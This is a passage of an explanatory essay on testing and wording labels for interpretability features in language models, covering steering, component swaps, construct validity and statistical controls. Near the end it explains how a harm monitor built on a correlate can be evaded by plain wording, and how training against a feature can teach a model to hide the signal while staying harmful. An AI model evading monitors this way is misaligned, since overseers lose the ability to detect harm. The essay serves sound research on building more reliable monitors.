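They also suggest a less obvious explanation, which they call speculative. Suppose a layer adds to each word's activation a transformed copy of the previous word's activation. A toxic word's activation then contains the toxicity vector **v**, and the following word's activation contains a transformed version, **Av**. A probe trained on the following word would find **Av** and predict toxicity well. But if the model's next word depends more on **v**, removing **Av** will have little effect. Both directions could be labeled "toxicity", although **v** means "this word is toxic"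 and **Av** means "the previous word was toxic".

A probe can also differ from the best steering direction because the probe has to cancel out irrelevant variation. Suppose one number in the activation is harm plus topic, and another is topic alone, with topic unrelated to harm. Subtracting the second from the first gives harm exactly, so the best probe is (1, −1). But harm changes only the first number, so the difference in means is (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction would also change the topic.

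Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

**w** ∝ (**Σ** + *λ***I**)⁻¹ **Δ**

Here **Δ** is the difference in means, **Σ** describes how activations vary among texts of the same class, and **I** is the identity matrix. When *λ* is very large, **w** points along **Δ**, and as *λ* shrinks, **w** corrects more for the variation within classes. The researchers compared directions at strengths that had the same average effect on the model's predictions for unrelated sentences, so no direction could do better just by disrupting the model more.

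In three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. The best directions for steering were closer to the difference in means. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means, while for sentiment the two were about equally effective. In a wider test, the best steering direction was either the best probe or a direction closer to the difference in means in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

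The choice of examples could explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Galeone and colleagues, whose difference in means steered the wrong way. For a third concept, "unknown", Sadeghi and Becker compared questions that a model mostly declined to answer with questions it could answer correctly, so their direction included the tendency to decline. Galeone and colleagues compared invented things with real ones, and their model usually answered in both cases. A researcher could reasonably label either direction "the model doesn't know".

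A failure to steer is weak evidence against a label. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that, across 24 pairs of contrasting concepts, steering worked better when the concept was more closely aligned with the model's output weights. Steering had no effect on some concepts that were present in the activations but not aligned with those weights. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering worked less well when the activation differences within training pairs pointed in inconsistent directions. That inconsistency could be a sign that the pairs don't all show the same concept.

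Galeone and colleagues also claim a double dissociation between detecting invented things and acting on the detection. Gemma detects them but makes up answers, while a small Llama model detects them and refuses to answer, although its detection and refusal directions are also nearly at right angles. A double dissociation in Teuber's sense would require a model with the opposite pattern to Gemma's, but Llama has both abilities. Such a model would refuse questions about invented things without being able to tell them from real ones, which hardly seems possible. The two models were also trained differently, so they may not have the same components.

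### Swapping one component

A more informative intervention is to move only the component that is supposed to carry the concept from one input to another. Suppose a researcher has labelled a direction **v**, of length 1, "harmful intent", and suspects that it tracks alarming words. Four requests about dogs cross the two properties:

- *A, harmful and alarming*: "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?"
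- *B, harmless and alarming*: "My dog ate rat poison. What should I do?"
- *C, harmful and plain*: "How much chocolate would stop my neighbour's dog from ever barking again?"
- *D, harmless and plain*: "My dog ate some chocolate. What should I do?"

To move the component from A to B, the researcher would:

1. Run the model on both requests and record the activations **a** and **b** at the same layer and at corresponding tokens.
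2. Calculate the position of each activation along **v**. Suppose it is 8 for A and 2 for B.
3. Run B again, replacing **b** with **b** + (8 − 2)**v**. Everything at right angles to **v** stays the same.
4. Let the later layers continue, and measure how much more likely the model is to refuse B.

If refusal depends on the component, each label predicts a different set of results:

| Swap | What differs | Harm | Alarming words | Harm or alarming words |
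|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A into B | Harm | Refusal rises | No change | No change |
| From B into D | Wording | No change | Refusal rises | Refusal rises |
| From C into D | Harm | Refusal rises | No change | Refusal rises |

A direction that mixes harm and wording should raise refusals in all three swaps. If refusals don't change in any swap, the model may not use the direction for refusals, and the test doesn't show what it represents.

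The harm pattern could still have other explanations. Both harmful requests concern a neighbour's dog and both harmless ones concern the user's own, so a component that tracks whose dog it is would produce the same pattern. Adding a harmless request about a neighbour's dog, such as "My neighbour's dog ate some chocolate. What should I do?", would reveal this. A component for the decision to refuse would also produce the pattern if the model refuses A and C but answers B and D. To rule that out, the researcher could measure the model's answer to a question about harm, as Zhao and colleagues did, and include harmful requests that the model accepts.

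Researchers should also swap more than a single component. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) studied how models choose which program to call for a request. It swapped the difference between two requests' activations in four ways: in full, only along the steering direction, only in the remaining dimensions, and along a random direction of the same length. It then measured how much of the original difference in the model's preference between two programs each swap restored. The full swap shows how much information is available at that point in the model, and the swap of the remaining dimensions shows how much the steering direction leaves out.

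Galeone and colleagues swapped only whole activations. When they moved activations from a run that produced plain JSON, a data format, into a run that wrapped the JSON in formatting marks, the marks disappeared in all ten trials. Such a swap locates the behaviour in certain layers but can't show which component is responsible for it.

### Random directions and weights

Some answers change when a model is steered in almost any direction. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown" on factual questions that the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently. This raised the share of questions the models declined to answer by 18 to 44 percentage points, while a random direction with the same side effect raised it by 1 to 9 points, so most of the change was specific to the chosen direction. The results were different for questions that the models had answered wrongly but got right in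 at least one of five other attempts. Steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these answers in the three models, and the random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. Without the random direction as a control, someone might have concluded that steering helped the models retrieve facts.

Having a larger effect than a random direction is still weak evidence for a feature's label. In an activation with 2,304 numbers, as in Gemma 2 2B, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature, so it barely overlaps with anything the model uses. A direction for the suspected correlate, adjusted to have the same side effect, would be a stricter comparison. If steering along "alarming words" produces as many refusals as steering along "harmful intent", the refusals don't support one label over the other.

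Researchers can also examine a feature through its weights, without using any texts. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) treat an SAE unit as a pair of directions, one that determines when the unit becomes active and one that it adds to the activation. Comparing the first with the model's input weights shows which words tend to activate the unit, and comparing the second with the output weights shows which words the unit promotes. Liu and Deng also calculate how the unit affects what the next layer attends to.

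In one study, about a quarter of the units in two Gemma 2 models met the criteria for promoting a coherent group of words, such as "trust", "trusted" and "distrust". To check this, the researchers compared the effect of removing such units with the effect of removing other units active at the same position, matched for size. Removing the units with coherent words had the larger effect on their predicted word in 88% to 100% of pairs.

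If a unit labelled "harmful intent" had input weights that match "kill" and "bomb", that would be a strong hint that it detects words rather than intent. Finding no such match would be much weaker evidence against word detection, because a unit in a middle layer can respond to alarming words through what earlier layers have computed from them. Many units also have no coherent group of words that matches their input or output weights.

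### Where the comparison with patients breaks down

A researcher can remove exactly one direction from a model, restore it, and then remove another, whereas a neuropsychologist usually meets a patient after the damage has happened and can't undo it. The intact model serves as the control, so the researcher doesn't have to assume that two individuals have the same components. The researcher can also write thousands of new test items, while a neuropsychologist soon runs out of familiar animals to show a patient.

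Studies of stroke patients have one advantage over experiments on models, because where a stroke damages the brain doesn't depend on a researcher's theory. Researchers usually derive a model's direction from texts they have already labelled. If the texts labelled harmful were also the ones with alarming words, removing the direction precisely won't show which of the two it represents.

Models also have no natural unit to damage. Researchers can remove a neuron, a direction, an SAE unit or a whole layer, and Guest and colleagues' results suggest that the choice can matter. Removing too little may have no effect because the model has the same information elsewhere, much as Chater's fruit-picker can switch to the other hand. In Gemma, two directions each separated invented from real things almost perfectly. They were nearly at right angles (a cosine of 0.11), so removing one would have left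 the other almost intact.

Strong interventions can also push activations outside their normal range. When Galeone and colleagues steered too hard, Gemma repeated "Paris" and Llama repeated "Tok", the beginning of "Tokyo". Sadeghi and Becker limited the side effects on unrelated sentences, but they note that directions with equal effects on those sentences may still disrupt the task by different amounts. The interpretability company Goodfire points out that steering in a straight line works when a concept lies along a line, and argues that when a concept lies on a curved surface, following that surface gives better control.

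Swapping in a value from another real input avoids extreme values, but it can still create a combination that the model never produces on its own, such as the harm value of a poisoning request inside a plea to save a dog. The model might then refuse because of the contradiction rather than the harm. Researchers can check for this by making the same swap between two harmful requests with different harm values, or by looking for real texts whose activations resemble the altered one.

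## How should a label be tested and worded?

Crossed texts and interventions each leave some rival explanations open, so neither can establish a label alone. In the 1950s, psychologists worked out how to combine such evidence for personality tests, which posed a similar problem. An anxiety questionnaire gives each person a score, but nobody can observe anxiety directly to check that the score measures it.

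### Construct validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) uses *construct* to mean an attribute, such as anxiety, that psychologists postulate to explain test scores. A test has *construct validity* to the extent that its scores reflect the construct. Researchers need evidence of construct validity when no other measure is good enough to serve as the standard. Harmful intent has no such measure, since dataset labels are only somebody's judgement.

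In the paper's main example, scores on an imaginary test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation, but anyone who claims that it measures proneness to anxiety has to consider rival interpretations, such as academic ambition. If the test measures anxiety, scores should also correlate with how tense a student's friends think he is and how badly he reasons after a painful electric shock. These correlations are 0.45 and 0.55. If it measures ambition, scores should correlate with social class and career aims. Those correlations are negligible, so anxiety is the better label.

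Cronbach and Meehl call the laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to observations its *nomological network*. For harmful intent, the network might include the predictions that the feature's activation rises when the user reveals a bad purpose and stays the same when someone replaces "kill" with a milder word without changing the purpose. If a prediction fails, the feature may not measure the concept, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may be faulty. A researcher can then change the label, but Cronbach and Meehl require fresh data for any new interpretation, because the researcher chose it to fit the old results.

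They also wanted researchers to say how much of the variation in scores the construct explains. Suppose we define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is unrelated to creativity. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed this advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

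### Convergent and discriminant validity

Campbell and Fiske (1959) argue in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that a measure should agree with independent ways of measuring the same trait (*convergent validity*) and shouldn't correlate too highly with measures of other traits (*discriminant validity*). Testing both requires at least two traits and two methods, because every score depends partly on the method.

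In one early study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The first correlation probably reflects how children rate one another more than it reflects courtesy. In another study, three parts of a "social intelligence" test correlated 0.23 to 0.31 with each other, and 0.29 to 0.40 with differently designed parts of a test of general mental alertness. So there was little reason to think that social intelligence was a separate trait.

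A researcher could test a harm label with two datasets whose texts were collected in different ways. They would derive a harm direction and an alarming-wording direction from each dataset, then score new texts with all four directions. The two harm scores should agree with each other more than either agrees with the wording score from its own dataset. If they don't, the directions mostly reflect the datasets.

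### A procedure

These ideas suggest an order of work for anyone who wants to label a feature:

1. Define the concept and say what it excludes.
2. List the correlates that could produce the same activations.
3. Build a test set that crosses the concept with the most plausible correlates.
4. Keep some wordings and domains out of the data used to find the feature, and test on those.
5. Compare the feature with the simplest detector that could do the same job.
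6. Intervene on the feature, if the label will say anything about what the model does with it.
7. Word the label according to which explanations survived.

The definition comes first because people who define a label differently can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who counts only open assault as aggressiveness and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness can convince the first that it doesn't. Research on sycophancy has the same problem. OpenAI reported changes to GPT-5 meant to reduce sycophancy, but Ye and colleagues note that the model still did badly on ELEPHANT, which uses a broader definition.

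In their checklist, Gupta and colleagues ask for a definition of one to three sentences in measurable terms, a list of similar cases that the definition excludes, and two to five other explanations for the expected result. Writing these down before the experiment makes it harder to overlook an inconvenient explanation afterwards.

### Three factors and eight cells

Suppose a researcher has found a feature that is much more active on harmful requests than on ordinary ones. She builds a crossed set with three yes/no factors: harmful intent (*H*), alarming wording (*W*) and a sensitive topic (*T*). Each factor is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The average activation turns out to be

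1 + 0.5*H* + 2*W* + 1*T*

The table gives an example and the average activation for each of the eight combinations. The last column adds an interaction, explained below.

| Request | *H* | *W* | *T* | Average activation | With an interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I bake rye bread?" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "How much paracetamol is safe in a day?" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| "How can I destroy my brother at chess?" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
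| "Which household poisons kill toddlers? I want to lock them away." | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| "My ex has blocked me. When does her gym close?" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| "How many sleeping pills would my aunt not notice in her tea?" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| "Write a note that will terrify my neighbour into moving." | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| "Which poison would kill my aunt without a trace?" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

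Ordinary collections of harmless and harmful requests consist mostly of the first and last kinds, whose averages differ by 3.5. Wording accounts for 2 of this difference (57%), topic for 1 (29%), and intent for 0.5 (14%), so the accurate label is "alarming wording".

In the crossed set, four pairs of rows differ only in intent, and the activation rises by 0.5 in every pair. With equal numbers of requests in each cell, intent explains only 5% of the variation among the eight averages, wording 76% and topic 19%. (These shares are smaller for weak factors because variance depends on the square of each effect.)

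Now suppose that the combination of harmful intent and alarming wording adds something extra:

1 + 0.5*H* + 2*W* + 1*T* + 3*HW*

Intent still adds only 0.5 when the wording is plain, but it adds 3.5 when the wording is alarming. The best label becomes "harmful intent in alarming words", and a cutoff of 5 on the row averages picks out exactly those two rows. A monitor built on this feature would still miss the poisoner who writes politely. If the researcher reported only the average effect of intent, which is 2, readers would not know that the monitor had this gap.

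Interactions are harder to measure than average effects. If activations within a cell have a standard deviation of 1.5 and each cell has 50 requests, the standard error is 0.15 for the average effect of intent and 0.3 for the interaction. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the average effect would take four times as many requests.

### New wordings, new domains and a simple rival

A detector can pass on a crossed set by learning the few phrases its builders used. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) tests whether models distinguish users who want recognition from users who want criticism. Both kinds of user end with the same message, such as one presenting a birdhouse, and an earlier clause reveals what they want. To keep a probe from passing by learning the wording of that clause, the study uses eight phrasings for each intention and always tests on one the probe has not seen.

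A feature's label determines which changes in the text should leave the feature active. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that a feature for a grammatical distinction should still activate when the words change, but a feature for a particular word need not.

A label's success in a new domain is weaker evidence than it seems, because a correlate can carry over too. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four models answer maths problems and questions about film actors, then asked each model whether it believed its own answer. Models usually believe their correct answers, so a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers could track either correctness or belief. Lu recorded activations before asking about belief and examined the cases where belief and correctness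 conflicted. For each model, Lu fitted a direction to correctness labels alone in each domain and tested it in the other. In all eight transfers, the direction ranked wrong answers that the model believed above right answers that it rejected.

The direction transferred, but "the model believes this answer" is a better label for it than "this answer is correct". Without the conflicting cases, the transfer would have looked like support for the wrong label. Lu studied only fairly confident judgements in models of up to 14 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

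The rival detector in step 5, such as the text-only baselines used with harm probes, should be as simple as the likely correlate. If a list of alarming words does as well as the feature on the crossed set, the result doesn't justify mentioning intent in the label.

### Choosing the best of many thousands

Researchers often find a feature by searching a whole SAE for the unit that best separates two groups of texts, but that unit's score on those texts will overstate how well it separates the groups. Suppose an SAE has 32,768 units, none of them related to harm, and a researcher tests them all on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. Each unit's AUC will vary by chance around 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the units vary independently, the best one will score about 0.67. On new texts, it will probably score about 0.5.

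A careless ranking can also select trivial units. In one experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), when units were ranked by how often they were active, the "most interpretable" ones all had "the" as their top token. The study also used one set of data to choose each unit's concept and another to judge it.

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) take this separation further in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*. Their model estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in Antarctic ice. They divided a million events into five sets: one to train the SAE, one to check its reconstructions, and one each to find features, test their labels and test their effects. They also repeated the training with four seeds.

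*Knockoffs* address the same problem statistically. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied them to units that might predict whether a film review is positive. The method works as follows:

1. A computer generates an artificial copy of each unit's activations. The copies have the same pattern of correlations as the originals but contain no further information about the reviews' labels.
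2. A classifier learns to predict the labels from the originals and copies together. It gives unit *j* a weight *βⱼ* and its copy a weight *β̃ⱼ*.
3. Each unit gets the score *Wⱼ* = |*βⱼ*| − |*β̃ⱼ*|. A useless unit is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so its score is equally likely to be negative or positive.
4. The number of units scoring −*t* or less therefore estimates how many useless units score *t* or more. The researcher keeps the units above the smallest *t* for which

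(1 + number of units with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number of units with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar examined the 512 most active of 32,768 units, and 129 passed. The formula implies that at most 11 units had equally large negative scores.

The 10% limit applies to the average over many repetitions, so more than 10% of these 129 units could be false discoveries. The limit also depends on the copies imitating the originals well. Enkhbayar generated them from bell curves, which fit poorly when a unit is zero on most texts. The paper describes the rejected units as noise or spurious correlations, but some may have had effects too small to detect.

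Fresh data and knockoffs protect against chance correlations, but they don't remove confounds. If nearly all the harmful texts contain alarming words, a feature that tracks those words can still predict which texts are labeled harmful in fresh data from the same source and outperform its knockoff copy.

### From activation to effect

Step 6 is necessary because a feature's activity poorly predicts the effect of changing the feature. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared two ways to predict the effect of removing a unit. The first used a linear probe, which was fitted to how the output varied with the unit's activity across texts. The second used the model's *gradient*, which measures how quickly the output changes when an activation moves slightly in any direction. If the edit is **Δ** and the gradient of the output is ∇*F*, the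 predicted change is approximately **Δ** · ∇*F*.

Among removals that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe in only 17% to 35%. The probe probably scored below chance partly because it read only the final token, so it predicted no change for units active only earlier in the text. A more general reason is that ordinary texts show how the model behaves with activations that occur in practice, and removing a unit can create an activation that no text has produced.

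Swapping a single component between matched texts is still a better test of a label than the gradient, which predicts an effect without explaining it. When the component is an SAE unit, the researcher should add only the intended change to the original activation, because replacing the activation with the SAE's edited copy would also delete whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

Even a successful edit may not show what the model normally does. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which a direction combined two components. One tracked the concept but did not affect the output. The other could affect the output but was normally inactive, and editing the direction changed the answer by activating it.

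If a feature is labeled "used by the model", the label should also name the output that depends on it. In the neutrino model, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found features for signal quality and brightness that passed their tests, but removing them hardly changed the predicted direction, so "used by the model" would have been misleading for that output. They then trained a second output on the same activations to estimate the error in the predicted direction. This output did depend on some of the features, so the label would have been accurate for those.

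### Levels of evidence, and the case for acting sooner

Gupta and colleagues propose three levels of evidence for claims about human-like misbehaviour in AI systems:

- *Behavioural* evidence shows that a model does something at a certain rate under stated conditions.
- *Functional* evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has a harmful effect in realistic use. If the effect is on people, researchers usually need to test it on people.
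- *Causal-mechanistic* evidence shows why the behaviour happens, through interventions and tests of other explanations.

A study can identify the cause of a behaviour without showing that the behaviour does any harm, so the levels are not cumulative. Behavioural evidence can justify monitoring, functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting a model, and causal evidence suits safety arguments that must hold in new conditions. Without an intervention, an active feature labelled "deception" is only correlational evidence, though the label may suggest a cause.

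Gupta and colleagues say their levels limit what researchers may claim, not what anyone may do. People can take precautions on weak evidence as long as they describe it as weak. This is a reply to the objection that waiting for causal proof could be reckless if missing a dangerous model would be far worse than a false alarm. Calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels long after their harms were apparent. But repeatedly exaggerating the evidence would waste limited safety resources and damage the field's credibility.

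A simple example supports this reply. If missing an attack is 1,000 times as bad as conducting an unnecessary review, a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above about 1 in 1,000. If a feature's activation raises the estimated chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, a review is justified whatever the feature represents, and the auditor gains nothing by calling it "intent to attack". The reply is less satisfying if decision-makers ignore every warning that comes with a caveat, but reporting the probability of an attack and how bad missing it would be is still better than overstating the label.

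### When a correlate is good enough

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who tests job applicants with blocks. The employer cares only whether the score predicts something useful, not whether workers can arrange blocks. A monitor can likewise use a correlate of harm.

The first feature in the table could serve as a monitor with a cutoff of 2.75, which separates the average scores for alarming wording from those for plain wording. Ignoring variation within cells, it would match the word detector on the ordinary set of 1,000 requests, catching 90% of the harmful ones and flagging 10% of the others. If people with bad purposes then learned to write more plainly, so that only 20% of harmful requests still contained alarming words, the monitor would catch only that 20%. Its false alarm rate would stay at 10%, so a developer who tracked only that rate would not notice the problem.

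Training can break the correlation too. If developers penalise a model whenever the feature is active, the model may learn to avoid alarming words while remaining just as likely to help with harm. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar problem with coaching for intelligence tests. The test may still be measuring ability if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as her score, but it is a poor measure if only the score improves. Developers who train against a feature therefore need a separate measure of harm, not used in training, to check whether it falls along with the feature's activity.

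A correlate is safest to use when nobody has a reason to avoid it and someone regularly checks that it still predicts harm. It is also good enough for finding material that people will then read, as in the practice audit where a feature led researchers to the planted documents.

### Sample labels

Cronbach and Meehl ask researchers to report the interpretation they propose, the evidence and reasoning behind it, and how well they think the evidence supports it. A full entry for a feature should include all of this, along with the model, the layer and the rival explanations not yet ruled out. The short label should claim no more than the entry supports.

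The samples below concern different hypothetical features. Their grades draw on Lamsiyah and colleagues, who grade evidence for a feature's description separately from evidence for its role in the model.

| Strength of evidence | What the researcher found | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Weak description | Most of the 20 requests with the highest activation are harmful | "Candidate: harmful requests" |
| Moderate description | It separates harmful from ordinary requests on fresh data, but nobody has controlled for wording or topic | "Separates harmful from ordinary requests in this dataset" |
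| Stronger description | In the crossed set, wording adds 2, topic 1 and intent 0.5, and new wordings give similar results | "Alarming wording, with some response to sensitive topics" |
| Stronger description | Intent has the largest effect in the crossed set, on new wordings and in new domains, and the feature beats a word-count classifier | "Expressed harmful intent in English requests" |
| Stronger description, moderate evidence of use | The same, and swapping the feature's value between matched requests changes refusals as predicted | "Expressed harmful intent in English requests; affects refusal" |
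| Stronger description and evidence of use | The same, and further controls rule out wording, topic, general disruption and routes that the model does not normally use | "Expressed harmful intent in English requests; normally contributes to refusal" |
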